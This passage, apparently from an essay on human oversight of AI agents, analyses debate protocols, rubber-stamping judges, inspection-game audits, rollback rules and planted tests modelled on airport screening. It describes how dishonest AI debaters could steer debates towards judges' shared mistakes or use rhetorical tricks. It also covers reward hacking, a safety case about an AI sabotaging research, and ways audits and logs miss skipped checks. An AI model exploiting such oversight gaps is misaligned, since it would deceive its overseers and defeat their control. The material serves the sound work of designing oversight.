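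This version can tolerate a little rubber-stamping. It assumes that the final answer isn't too sensitive to human judgement. If the chance of a "yes" changes by at most some amount on every question, the chance of a final "yes" changes by less than *K* times that amount. When a share *q* of raters says "yes" to everything, the chance of a "yes" rises by at most *q* on any question, so the chance of a final "yes" changes by less than *Kq*. With careful raters, the process gives the right answer more than two thirds of the time, so it stays right more than half the time as long as *Kq* is at most 1/6. That allows one rater in six to rubber-stamp if *K* is 1, but only one in sixty if *K* is 10.

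Beyond that limit, the protocol may reliably produce the conclusion that inattentive raters support. The 2023 paper leaves open whether debate can work when the oracle answers some questions wrongly.

The 2025 **prover-estimator debate** protocol addresses a different weakness, which is that an argument can contain a flaw neither AI can locate. Suppose the proponent claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. The proponent splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. Both AIs can quickly test that a factor exists, but neither can tell which range contains one, so the critic can't point to the false claim.

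In the new protocol, the critic only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The proponent then points out which estimate is wrong and in which direction, and the debate continues on that claim. If the proponent can't locate the flaw either, it can't exploit the critic's uncertainty. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, so a guarantee of this kind depends on the proof being correct as well as on the judge.

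An honest proponent can win only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion changes little if each supporting claim is slightly uncertain. The paper measures stability with ρ (rho). If each claim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance. For example, if two thirds of studies support a drug, ρ is 4 for the claim that most of them do.

Stability doesn't protect the protocol from careless judges. The human judge answers only in the last round, which has the largest reward. With ρ = 4 and three levels of sub-claims, the theorem guarantees an honest proponent an average reward of at least 1/256, while the last round's reward can be as high as 1. If the judge errs on a share *e* of final questions, the average reward could fall by as much as *e*. An error rate above 1/256 could therefore void the guarantee, although an honest proponent might still win in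 practice.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of arguments more simply. The proponent lists the supporting claims and says which are true. The critic can win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, the critic picks a claim at random, with higher probabilities for the claims that matter most, and the process repeats until a person judges the last claim.

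Suppose the proponent falsely says that two thirds of the papers on a topic support a conclusion, when at most half do. At least a quarter of the papers it lists as supporting must be misreported, so picking one of them at random finds a misreported paper at least a quarter of the time. If the proponent claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single misreported paper could change the result, and the proponent loses for relying on such a fragile majority.

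With ρ = 4 and three levels, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, and about 290 runs catch it with 99% probability. Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. If every step is that sensitive, the critic and the judge together need at least 58 human answers to be right 95% of the time under any protocol. To do better, a protocol would have to use knowledge of how people reach their judgements.

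The proof assumes that the judge always answers correctly, but we can calculate what happens otherwise. If judges approve half of the final claims without looking, the number of runs needed roughly doubles to 590. Wrong rejections are far more damaging. If judges mistakenly reject one true claim in a hundred, an honest proponent has a 95% chance of at least one wrong rejection over 290 runs, which counts as being caught in a lie. Asking several more people about each rejected claim would fix this, provided they didn't all make the same mistake.

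### Why shared mistakes are worse than random ones

Suppose judges get one question in a hundred wrong. If their mistakes are random, a dishonest debater wins about 1% of debates, and training still rewards honesty. But if the judges always get the same kind of question wrong, a dishonest debater could learn to steer every debate towards such a question and win every time. Repeating the question or averaging over more judges removes only the random mistakes.

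Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, rely on the distinction between random and systematic errors by judges. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Theirs concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. One step requires that judges reward correct answers reliably enough. Buhl and colleagues expect that random errors "should wash out over the course of training", so they worry only about systematic ones.

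Buhl and colleagues propose testing judges in trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where the right answer is known. Where it is not known, developers could check whether judgements look reasonable and whether judges show known biases. Buhl and colleagues admit that results from mathematics may not carry over to other subjects, that people may have biases nobody has identified, and that it is unclear how low systematic error must be. They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure.

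This plan does not handle skipped checks well. A judge who skips the hard questions makes a systematic error even if their reasoning is unbiased, and trial debates with attentive judges would not reveal it. The sketch also has an AI imitate the human judges during training to save their time. If the judges skip hard questions, an accurate imitation will approve the same faults they do.

Protocol design can sometimes turn a mistake that judges share into a random one. For example, if the speaking order is random, a lazy judge who always picks the first speaker is in effect tossing a coin. Liu and colleagues found that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the study used only four stories and kept the speaking order fixed within each, so differences between the stories could explain the gap.

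Randomising the order doesn't help against rhetoric. In the main part of the same experiment, 369 people each read an AI debate about who had committed a crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was right. The average trick probably has less effect, because Liu and colleagues kept only those that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, but training a debater would also select for tricks that work.

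### An experiment with 507 human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate helps people who start with mistaken beliefs. They recruited 507 judges online and wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known areas of science and technology. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Each judge picked a statement, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, and picked again.

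In the main test, 92 judges read a debate between two copies of the model, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Another 80 judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the statements, whether true or false. The researchers also ran the debates with AI judges from several companies, all weaker than the debaters on standard benchmarks.

| Judges | Right before | Right after |
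|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People who questioned one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic), debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B (Google), debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate helped the judges, moving 19 of them from the false statement to the true one and only four the other way. The adviser changed about as many minds for the worse as for the better. It raised the judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than debate did, but did not make them right more often.

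The judges' accuracy after the debate is less impressive than their improvement. Guessing between the two statements would give 50%, and with 92 judges the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 67%. Among those who began with a mistaken belief about the general topic, only 44% chose the true statement after the debate, up from 20%. Majority votes among groups of three judges gave 62.5% accuracy, but letting people discuss the debate in a chat room did not improve accuracy.

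The title's contrast with AI models is also about how much debate improved accuracy, not how accurate the judges were. Most of the larger AI models already knew the facts, so they had little to gain from a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse after reading one, though the drop could be due to chance, and it was still right far more often than people were. The result for Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, is a stronger warning, since the debates lowered its accuracy to the level of guessing.

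AI judges don't get bored, but many still approve too readily, as human rubber-stampers do. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that wrong approvals made up at least 70% of AI judges' errors in 14 of the 20 set-ups they reviewed. Such judges can still be useful. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton's team provided the first evidence that training through debate leads to less reward hacking than standard training on AI feedback. In reward hacking, a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

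### The judges that experiments leave out

Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people to get 507 judges. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and randomly removed others to balance the groups, so fewer than 27% of the recruits were excluded for carelessness. Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of 400 people (8%) for failing a question about the story or reading faster than 400 words a minute. Yet all 400 had perfect approval ratings on the recruitment site, could earn a bonus for the right verdict and had to keep each speech open for a minimum time.

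These exclusions make sense for a study of whether debate can help people who read it, but with them, both experiments measure something close to detection, *d*, with compliance fixed near 1. A developer who applies the results to all its annotators assumes that they comply too.

We can estimate the effect of putting inattentive judges back. If a share *q* of judges ignores the debate and repeats their first answers, accuracy is 57.6% − *q* × 16.3 percentage points. At *q* = 0.27, debate adds about 12 points instead of 16. At *q* = 0.47, accuracy falls to 50% and the judgements carry no signal. Above that, they reward the false statement more often than the true one, because these judges were wrong more often than right before the debate. The threshold is uncertain with so few judges, and the researchers had written the false statements to be plausible. But the estimate shows how skipping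 the debate can reverse the signal instead of just weakening it when judges fall back on a shared misconception.

Paid participants also do less judging than working annotators. Each person in these two experiments judged a single debate, so the experiments did not test the effects of the fatigue described in the previous section. A more informative experiment would have annotators judge debates for a full working day, keep the careless ones in the analysis, and measure accuracy separately for questions that take ten seconds to check and those that take ten minutes.

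## Preventing, punishing and repairing skipped checks

A company that expects its reviewers to skip some checks can respond in three ways. It can make skipping impossible, which theorists of normative systems call regimentation. It can forbid skipping, look for it and penalise it, which is enforcement. Or it can adopt a contrary-to-duty rule, which specifies what must happen after someone breaks a duty.

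For Ana and Ben, regimentation could mean release software that refuses any change without two recorded approvals. Enforcement could mean a manager who audits some of their approvals. Under a contrary-to-duty rule, if a change turns out to be unchecked, the software might roll it back or reduce the agent's permissions until someone does the check.

### What a hard stop can force

A hard stop is a technical block that makes a forbidden step impossible. Release software can enforce the two approvals perfectly because they are recorded and it can count them, but it can't detect whether Ana read the change before she approved it.

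Suppose Ben does not review 100 of the 1,000 changes each month, and they go live with only Ana's approval. Once the company installs the hard stop, every change has both approvals. If Ben now reads those 100 changes, he will spot nine in ten of the harmful ones. If he approves them without reading them, just to clear the queue, the company is no safer than before, and it no longer has the missing signatures that used to show which changes only one person had approved.

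The one-minute delay on the "approve" button suggested earlier would stop Ben from approving a file immediately, but he could still open it and look at something else. Hard stops are much better at preventing actions than at making people think. If a company knows that an agent should never delete a live database, it is better off blocking the deletion than requiring a reviewer's approval.

Rules are easy to turn into technical constraints once an activity moves onto computers, but Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that removing people's ability to break rules can make society less safe. In one of their examples, a robot guide dog disobeys an order to cross at a green light because a car is running a red light.

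The night-time repair described earlier poses the same problem, because a hard stop would block it along with harmful changes. The company could let one engineer release a change alone if the software alerts the whole team and somebody reviews the change in the morning. It would then need to track how often people use this option, because a team that uses it every day has in effect abandoned the second approval.

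### The inspection game

Game theorists model enforcement as an inspection game. Ana decides whether to check a change or skip it, and an auditor decides whether to audit her approval. Ana loses *e* if she checks and *f* if an audit catches her skipping. The auditor loses *a* by auditing and gains *b* by catching a skip. We assume for now that an audit always reveals a skip, that *f* is larger than *e*, and that *b* is larger than *a*.

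| | The auditor audits | The auditor doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| Ana checks | Ana −*e*, auditor −*a* | Ana −*e*, auditor 0 |
| Ana skips | Ana −*f*, auditor *b* − *a* | Ana 0, auditor 0 |

If Ana always checks, audits are a waste, so the auditor stops. Ana then starts skipping, which makes audits worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, both choose at random.

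Ana is willing to randomise only if skipping and checking leave her equally well off on average. If the auditor audits with probability *y*, this means *yf* = *e*, so *y* = *e*/*f*. If Ana skips with probability *x*, an audit is worth *xb* − *a* on average. The auditor is indifferent when this is zero, so *x* = *a*/*b*.

If *e* = 5, *f* = 50, *a* = 10 and *b* = 100, all in minutes of working time, the auditor audits 10% of approvals and Ana skips 10% of checks. If the company doubles the penalty to 100, the audit rate falls to 5%, but Ana still skips 10%. The harsher penalty would make her more careful if audits stayed at 10%, but then the audits would catch too few skips to be worth the auditor's time.

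*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) traces this argument to the political scientist George Tsebelis. He used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating an opponent as a fixed risk when that opponent reacts to you. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) describes the result as a strategic incentive effect, in which each side's incentives change only the other side's behavior.

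In this model, a company can reduce skipping by making audits shorter or by placing more value on catching skipped checks. If better logs cut an audit from 10 minutes to 5, Ana skips 5% of checks instead of 10%. With two independent reviewers and *d* = 0.9, the number of harmful changes that go live then falls from about 0.36 a month to 0.21.

### Promising to audit

The paradox disappears if the auditor can commit to an audit rate in advance. Suppose the company announces that it will audit 12% of approvals, whatever it finds. Ana now loses 0.12 × 50 = 6 minutes on average when she skips a check, and checking takes 5, so she does best by checking every change. The company audits only slightly more than it did in equilibrium, but Ana no longer skips. A harsher penalty is now useful too, since doubling it would let the company promise 6% instead of 12%.

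von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, calls this "inspector leadership", following work by Michael Maschler in 1966. His inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period, as when looking for thefts of nuclear material. Suppose a manager can audit on one day of each working week, and that being caught costs Ana as much as a successful skip gains her. By von Stengel's formula, the manager should audit on Monday with probability 1/6. If the audit hasn't happened yet, the probability rises to 1/5 on Tuesday, 1/4 on Wednesday and 1/3 on Thursday, and the manager audits on Friday for certain.

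If the manager commits to this schedule, Ana follows the rules until the audit happens, but then has no reason to check anything for the rest of the week. A company can avoid this by selecting each approval for audit independently, so that an audit on Monday doesn't make one on Tuesday less likely. It can also use logs to audit last week's approvals, whereas von Stengel's inspector has to be there when the violation happens.

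The manager may find it hard to keep the promise. Once Ana checks everything, audits find nothing but still take ten minutes each, so the manager will be tempted to stop. If Ana expects the audits to stop, the promise won't change her behavior. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, finds that the best arrangement under full commitment includes random inspections, but that the inspecting side's preferred equilibrium under limited commitment uses only predictable ones.

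*Commitment versus Flexibility* suggests that an enforcer can bind itself through contracts with employees. A company could hire someone to audit 12% of approvals and judge that person on audits completed instead of skips found. The company would then be less free to move audits to wherever skipping turned out to be common.

Some of that freedom may be worth keeping, because inspectors can use past behavior to decide whom to inspect. *Experimental study of Compliance and leverage* (Cason and Ganghadaran, 2006) describes a model by Winston Harrington in which the inspection rate depends on a firm's record. The firm may comply even when complying costs more than the expected penalty in that period. A company could likewise audit Ana more often after it catches her skipping checks. But if a clean record brought her audit rate below *e*/*f*, she could gain by skipping again.

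### Punishment built into the software

People can get bored with audits that find nothing, so a company could have software impose the penalties. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, by Brafman and Tennenholtz, studies a system in which the designer controls some agents and the others pursue their own interests. The designer permanently programs some of the controlled agents to punish anyone who breaks the rules, and lets everyone know. If the threat is strong enough, rational agents obey and the punishers never have to act.

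The threat works only if there are enough punishers. In one example, an agent earns 2 by obeying, 10 by cheating an obedient agent who doesn't punish, and −5 by cheating a punisher. Compared with obeying, cheating therefore gains 8 or loses 7, so it is unprofitable only if there are more than eight punishers for every seven other obedient agents. If cheating a punisher lost 70 instead of 7, one punisher for every eight others would be enough.

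Release software that suspended Ana's right to approve changes after a proven skip would be a punisher of this kind. One such program would be enough, because every change passes through it. But Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that the agents they want to deter calculate their own advantage and that no reliable agent fails by accident, whereas people also forget things. If Ana intends to check all 1,000 changes and forgets one in a hundred, a 12% audit will catch about one of these lapses a month. The software would then regularly punish a careful reviewer for lapses that no threat can prevent.

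### How people respond to penalties

In experiments, harsher penalties work better than the inspection game predicts. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009), 196 people earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another, while the other half could pay to inspect them and earned a reward for each thief they caught. A theft gained 5 points. The penalty for being caught was 6 points in one set of 15 rounds and 25 points in another, and some groups had the harsher penalty first.

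| | Theft, low penalty | Theft, high penalty | Inspections, low penalty | Inspections, high penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 50% | 50% | 83% | 20% |
| Typical rounds | 54–72% | 33–52% | 48–64% | 31–56% |

The second row covers the middle half of the rounds for each order of penalties. The high penalty reduced theft, while inspectors cut back on inspections much less than the theory predicted. Rauhut and Junker reproduced this pattern in simulations by making people's decisions about half random. A harsher penalty may therefore reduce skipping in practice, if auditors don't respond by auditing less. They may cut back more in a real company than in 15 rounds of a game with frequent thefts, because a manager has other work and may find nothing for months.

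Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated people who copy more successful peers instead of calculating their best choice. In finite populations, harsh penalties and penalties barely larger than the gain from violating both suppressed violations, while intermediate penalties worked worst. When inspectors were very scarce compared with the people they inspected, the penalty no longer mattered. If violations started out rarer than the threshold *a*/*b*, inspecting wasn't worthwhile, and everyone ended up violating. The model is stylised, but a careful team could also end up skipping checks if its managers stopped auditing because they never found anything.

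People also misjudge their chance of being caught. *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) reports an experiment with 675 people in groups of three. One member could take money intended for the German Red Cross, knowing the penalty but not the chance of detection. Another member had chosen that chance from five levels. When a participant had chosen the penalty, harsher penalties tended to come with higher chances of detection, but the potential takers' average guesses barely changed with the penalty. They guessed the exact level 28% to 42% of the time, depending on how the experiment assigned the choices, compared with 20% for random guessing.

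A promised audit rate works only if reviewers know about it and believe it. If the company audits 12% of approvals but Ana thinks it audits 5%, she expects to lose 2.5 minutes by skipping a check and 5 by doing it. Publishing the number of audits each month would be easy and could correct her estimate.

The choice between penalties and rewards also affects the auditor's incentives. *Encouraging compliance* (2014) reports that, in an inspection game, standard theory predicts that bonuses for compliance can encourage violations when they come out of the auditor's budget. If the auditor must pay Ana a bonus worth ten minutes whenever an audit finds that she did the check, auditing careful reviewers becomes more expensive, and the equilibrium skip rate rises from 10% to about 18%. In the paper's experiment, fines did deter violations.

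Giving the auditor the proceeds of a fine has the opposite effect, because a larger fine then raises *b* and lowers *a*/*b*. Baumann, Bienenstock and colleagues (2022), in *Fines as enforcers' rewards or as a transfer to society at large?*, found evidence that fines deter more when enforcers receive the money, even if the chance of detection stays the same. But paying auditors per catch would give them a reason to report honest lapses as deliberate skips.

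### Audits that miss skips

Real audits are less reliable than those in the basic game. A log may show that Ana had a file open for four minutes, but not whether she read it. Suppose an audit detects a skipped check with probability *h* and wrongly flags a completed one with probability *w*. Skipping then raises Ana's chance of a penalty by only *y*(*h* − *w*), so the company must promise an audit rate above *e*/(*f*(*h* − *w*)).

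With the earlier figures, perfect audits deter skipping if the audit rate is above 10%. If audits miss half of all skips, the rate must exceed 20%. If they also wrongly flag one careful reviewer in ten, it must exceed 25%. When *h* and *w* are equal, no audit rate deters skipping, because Ana is just as likely to be penalised if she does the work as if she skips it.

Reviewers can deliberately make audits less reliable. *Endogenous Inspectability* (Heyes, 1994) describes how a polluting firm might invest in being harder to inspect, for example by setting up "sanitised areas", clean parts of a plant that serve no purpose except to be shown to inspectors. A reviewer can similarly leave a file open while doing something else, so that they appear to be reading it.

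If Ana can completely hide a skipped check with less effort than checking takes, no penalty, however large, will make her check. A harsher penalty may only lead people who used to skip openly to hide it. The company then needs evidence that is harder to fake than an open file, such as whether Ana catches a planted test.

Penalties can also stop people from reporting their own lapses. Suppose Ana realises that she approved a change without reading it. If the company treats a confession like a caught skip, she loses 50 minutes by confessing. With a 12% audit rate, she loses only 6 minutes on average by staying silent, so she says nothing and the change stays live.

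She will report the lapse if doing so takes her less than 6 minutes. But it should take at least 5, or she could save time by skipping checks and then reporting them. Requiring her to do the check late and write a one-line note would take between 5 and 6 minutes. A higher audit rate would leave more room for error, since at 20% any time between 5 and 10 minutes would work.

This calculation leaves out embarrassment and fear for one's job, which may matter more to Ana than a few minutes. If so, the company has to make owning up safe for her career as well as quick. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) analyses a formal arrangement of this kind. The person under inspection pays a fine while reporting non-compliance, and the inspector suspends inspections meanwhile because the problem has already been disclosed.

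### Rules for when a check is missing

Gasparini and colleagues include two contrary-to-duty rules in their example of the sea guard. The drone must monitor the restricted area, and if it doesn't, the helicopter must. One of the vehicles must intercept any intruder, and if none does, one must send a report to headquarters. A software company could write a similar chain:

1. Two reviewers must check every change before it goes live.
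2. If the log shows that a reviewer skipped the check, somebody must do it by noon the next day.
3. If nobody has done it by noon, the software rolls the change back.
4. If the software can't undo the change, the agent may make no more changes of that kind until somebody has checked it.

Such rules often cause contradictions in traditional logics of duty. They also don't fit a model that assumes full obedience. Deleting Ana's forbidden moves from the map described earlier also removes every live, unread change, so the map can't show what to do about one. Gasparini and colleagues instead rank all possible situations from most to least compliant, so a rule can require the best one still available. A contrary-to-duty rule can also limit the damage when more people break the rules than the protocol's resilience allows.

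At *c* = *d* = 0.9, about 0.36 harmful changes go live each month. If the log reveals every skipped check and somebody does it the next day with the usual care, only 0.1 harmful changes a month stay live, the same as if both reviewers had complied fully. The other 0.26 are live for about a day at most.

The late checks add up to about 200 a month, the same number that Ana and Ben skipped. If they have to do these themselves, skipping saves them no time, which removes much of the temptation without any further penalty. Comparing the log with the approvals costs the company almost nothing. This means that *a* in the inspection game is close to zero, and so is the equilibrium rate of skipping that the log can detect.

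This doesn't address skips that are missing from the log, and a late check can't retrieve customer data that an agent has already sent to an outside server. The company needs a hard stop before any irreversible action. Reviewers may also become less careful if they assume that somebody will repair any mistake later.

Reducing the agent's permissions can limit further harm even when the first change is irreversible. If reviewers check only 700 of the 1,000 changes, the company can restrict the agent to 700 a month until the reviewers have more time. Whoever wants the agent's output then gets less of it when checks are missed, and that person may be the same manager who set the reviewers' deadline.

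The response should also depend on how the skipped checks combine. Gasparini and colleagues rank the severity of each violation separately, but acknowledge that two moderate ones can be much worse together. So the software could immediately roll back the ten or so changes a month that both Ana and Ben skip, and leave the changes that one of them has checked until the next day.

### When a skipped check points to a bad rule

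Slavkovik and colleagues argue that detecting violations isn't enough, because people break rules for different reasons. They separate unintentional violations from four kinds of disobedience, by which they mean intentional violations. Applied to Ana, their scheme would look like this:

| What Ana does | Kind of violation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a check because she didn't know about a new rule | Unintentional | Milder response, clearer rules or a better interface |
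| Skips checks quietly to save time | Direct disobedience | Penalty, and possibly better monitoring |
| Releases an urgent repair alone and explains why | Justified exception | No penalty, or a reduced one |
| Openly refuses to review spelling corrections, calls for a new rule and accepts the penalty | Civil disobedience | Penalty, and a record that the rule may need reform |
| Approves everything unread and boasts about it | Trolling | Penalty, with no effect on reform |

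The scheme separates the rule from the decision to punish. When a manager waives the penalty for an urgent repair, the violation stays on record, so the company can still see that its engineers needed 30 exceptions last month. If the evidence doesn't support Ana's justification, the scheme classifies her violation as direct disobedience.

Slavkovik and colleagues developed the scheme from examples and haven't tested it on real violations. They acknowledge that it assumes the institution doesn't make mistakes, and that people should be able to contest the institution's decisions.

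A more practical problem is that the scheme misclassifies the most common kind of skipping in AI oversight. Suppose Ana has 90 requests to answer in an hour and approves most of them unread. She knows she is breaking the rule, tries not to draw attention to it and doesn't protest. Under the scheme, this counts as direct disobedience and the suggested remedy is better monitoring, although the rule is unworkable.

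People often get around an unworkable rule without protesting. The Sydney nurses nearly always completed the double-check but hardly ever did it independently, and some OpenAI staff stopped the constant requests by allowing every "python" command.

A company can learn from quiet workarounds by counting how many reviewers use each one. If one reviewer in fifty skips a check, the cause probably lies with that reviewer, but if nearly everyone skips it, the company should examine the rule. In that case, "everyone does it" is useful evidence of a problem with the rule, even if it doesn't justify what any one person did.

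Reviewers may skip a check because it is tedious, even if it matters, so widespread skipping doesn't prove that the check is useless. To find out whether it is, the company can have somebody carefully check a random sample of the skipped changes. If 500 skipped changes to help pages contain nothing harmful, the true rate of harm among them is probably below 0.6%, and the company might reasonably stop requiring two approvals for help pages. If a sample of skipped changes to the payment system contains three harmful ones, the check is necessary, and the company should give reviewers more time or the agent less work.

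Punishing open protest would make such problems harder to find, because a company that penalises the one reviewer who says a rule can't work will teach the others to break it quietly. Slavkovik and colleagues do have a reason for penalising civil disobedience, since accepting a penalty helps to distinguish a protest from an excuse. But the company would do better to let reviewers challenge a rule before they break it, and to tell them its decision.

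## Testing reviewers and helping them check

A company can test whether Ana reads what she approves by giving her a harmful change to review and seeing whether she rejects it. Planted tests like this measure her catch rate in ordinary work, which reflects both the checks she skips and the faults she misses while looking. Anthropic gave each of the 1,053 testers in its experiment one planted test. Airports give their security staff hundreds a year, and their records show what such tests can measure and where the results are misleading.

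### What a log can prove

A log records how long a file was open, but not whether anybody read it. It can still sometimes prove that a check didn't happen, since nobody reads 2,000 lines in three seconds. If Ben opened only 800 of the month's 1,000 changes, his compliance rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8.

A manager can learn a little more from trends. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, review times that don't rise when the agent's work gets more complex, and reviewers who disagree with the agent less and less. Each of these has an innocent explanation. Ana may be faster because she now knows the code, and she may disagree less because the agent has improved. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that its measures tend to lose their value once people are judged by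 them (Goodhart's law).

Planting 29 harmful changes for reviewers to find takes far less work than having an expert recheck everything the reviewers have handled. If one change in a hundred is harmful, the expert would have to go through about 2,900 changes to learn how the reviewers dealt with 29 harmful ones.

### False weapons in real luggage

At many airports, the X-ray machine sometimes inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection (TIP). Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle, which is older than airport screening, to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

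Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe how threat image projection works in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The machine adds false threats to between 1% and 4% of bags. When a screener suspects something and presses a button, the machine immediately reveals whether the threat was false. If it was, the screener must inspect the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. According to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), a screener who overlooks a false threat for too long also gets a message.

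Buser and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport between 2015 and 2019. They compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher TIP scores also did better on the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of success, so if one screener caught 79% of items, a screener with the higher score would catch about 85%.

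The covert-test average of 79% was lower than the average TIP score. So TIP is good for comparing screeners or following a team over time, but a screener who finds 90% of the false threats will probably find fewer of the real ones.

One likely reason is that some false threats are recognizably fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene. In some, the threat lay in plain view, where no terrorist would put it. In others, it seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. The problem was mostly placement. Screeners found fault with 65% of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag.

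### Do the tests make screeners better?

Airports also use TIP to try to improve detection, because it shows screeners threats more often and gives them feedback on their performance. Every screener in the study by Buser and colleagues worked with TIP, so the study had no comparison group, and the evidence that TIP improves detection is indirect.

Making threats more common probably had only a small effect at this airport, because false threats were still rare, appearing in 2.9% of bags. People search much better when half the displays contain a target, but an airport can't put false threats in half its bags.

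The feedback may do more. *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012) suggests that people try to keep their misses and false alarms about equal. When targets are rare, misses are rare too, so people become reluctant to raise an alarm. When false feedback made people think they had missed more targets, they detected more. A TIP message after a miss has a similar effect without the deceit. Constant confirmation that there was nothing to find also seems to make people less suspicious, and TIP avoids this by giving no message when a screener correctly clears an ordinary bag.

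Practice with rare events might also help. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes a simulation of video surveillance in which people missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours. A researcher proposed that guards could improve through repetition, as adults do when they learn vocabulary. All this makes it plausible that planted tests improve reviewers somewhat, but a company has a much better reason to use them to measure reviewers than to improve them.

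### Twenty-nine catches in a row

Suppose a company wants to show that Ana catches more than 90% of harmful changes. If her true catch rate is *p*, and her results on different tests are independent, she catches all of *n* planted tests with probability *pⁿ*. At *p* = 0.9, she would catch 28 in a row about 5.2% of the time and 29 in a row about 4.7% of the time. So the company needs at least 29 tests, all caught, to show with 95% confidence that her rate is above 90%. If she misses one, it needs at least 46.

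| Catch rate to show | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 5 | 8 |
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

Good reviewers will often fail this test. Someone who catches 95% of harmful changes has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row, so a failed run is poor evidence that Ana's true catch rate is below 90%. If she catches 23 of 29, her true rate could plausibly be between 62% and 90%.

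Managers can also cheat by accident. A manager who keeps testing until a reviewer gets 29 successes in a row will eventually pass almost anybody, so the company has to fix the number of tests beforehand. If twenty reviewers each have a true success rate of exactly 90%, about one will still pass by luck.

At the airport's rate of 2.9%, someone who reviews 1,000 changes a month would see 29 planted tests. Ten such reviewers would see 290, enough to estimate the team's average detection rate to within about five percentage points. Most companies should start with this average, because a safety argument usually depends on the team's performance and comparing individuals takes many more tests.

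Buser and colleagues measured how many tests a screener needs for a reliable score. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from chance. On average, a screener needed 125 tests for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. The researchers recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. At 29 tests a month, Ana would need more than seven months to reach 0.8, so suspending her after one bad month would mostly punish her for bad luck.

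If two reviewers see the same planted tests, the results can also show whether their misses are independent. Suppose Ana and Ben each miss 19% of 200 shared tests. If their misses are independent, they will both miss about 7 of the same tests. Under THERP's high dependence, they will both miss about 23. Counting shared misses gives much better evidence than an analyst's guess about which level of dependence applies, and collecting the data takes about seven months.

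The method works badly for reviewers who see few items. A team that approves five releases a week handles 260 a year. At the airport's rate, the team would see about eight planted tests a year and need almost four years to reach 29. To reach 29 in one year, more than one release in ten would have to be a test. The reviewers would then be far more suspicious than usual, so the result would overstate their ordinary catch rate.

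If the planted harms differ from real attacks, running more tests won't correct the measured catch rate. Suppose Ana catches 95% of obviously destructive commands but only 40% of attacks hidden in familiar scripts. If four fifths of the tests are destructive commands and the rest are hidden attacks, she scores 84%. If the proportions are reversed in real attacks, she catches only 51% of them. A company should report results separately for each type of harm. A reviewer who works behind a classifier needs tests that the classifier lets through.

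A catch rate also doesn't measure how Ana treats harmless changes, so she could pass every test by rejecting everything. TIP has this weakness too, because the system at the airport didn't record false alarms in a usable form. The company needs to track how often she rejects changes that turn out to be fine.

Finally, planted tests measure only the product of compliance and detection. To separate the two, the company could show Ana similar tests in a session where she knows she must examine every item. If she catches 90% of them in that session and 60% in ordinary work, her estimated compliance rate is about 0.67. This estimate is probably a little low, because she will also be more alert in the special session.

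### How to plant a bad change

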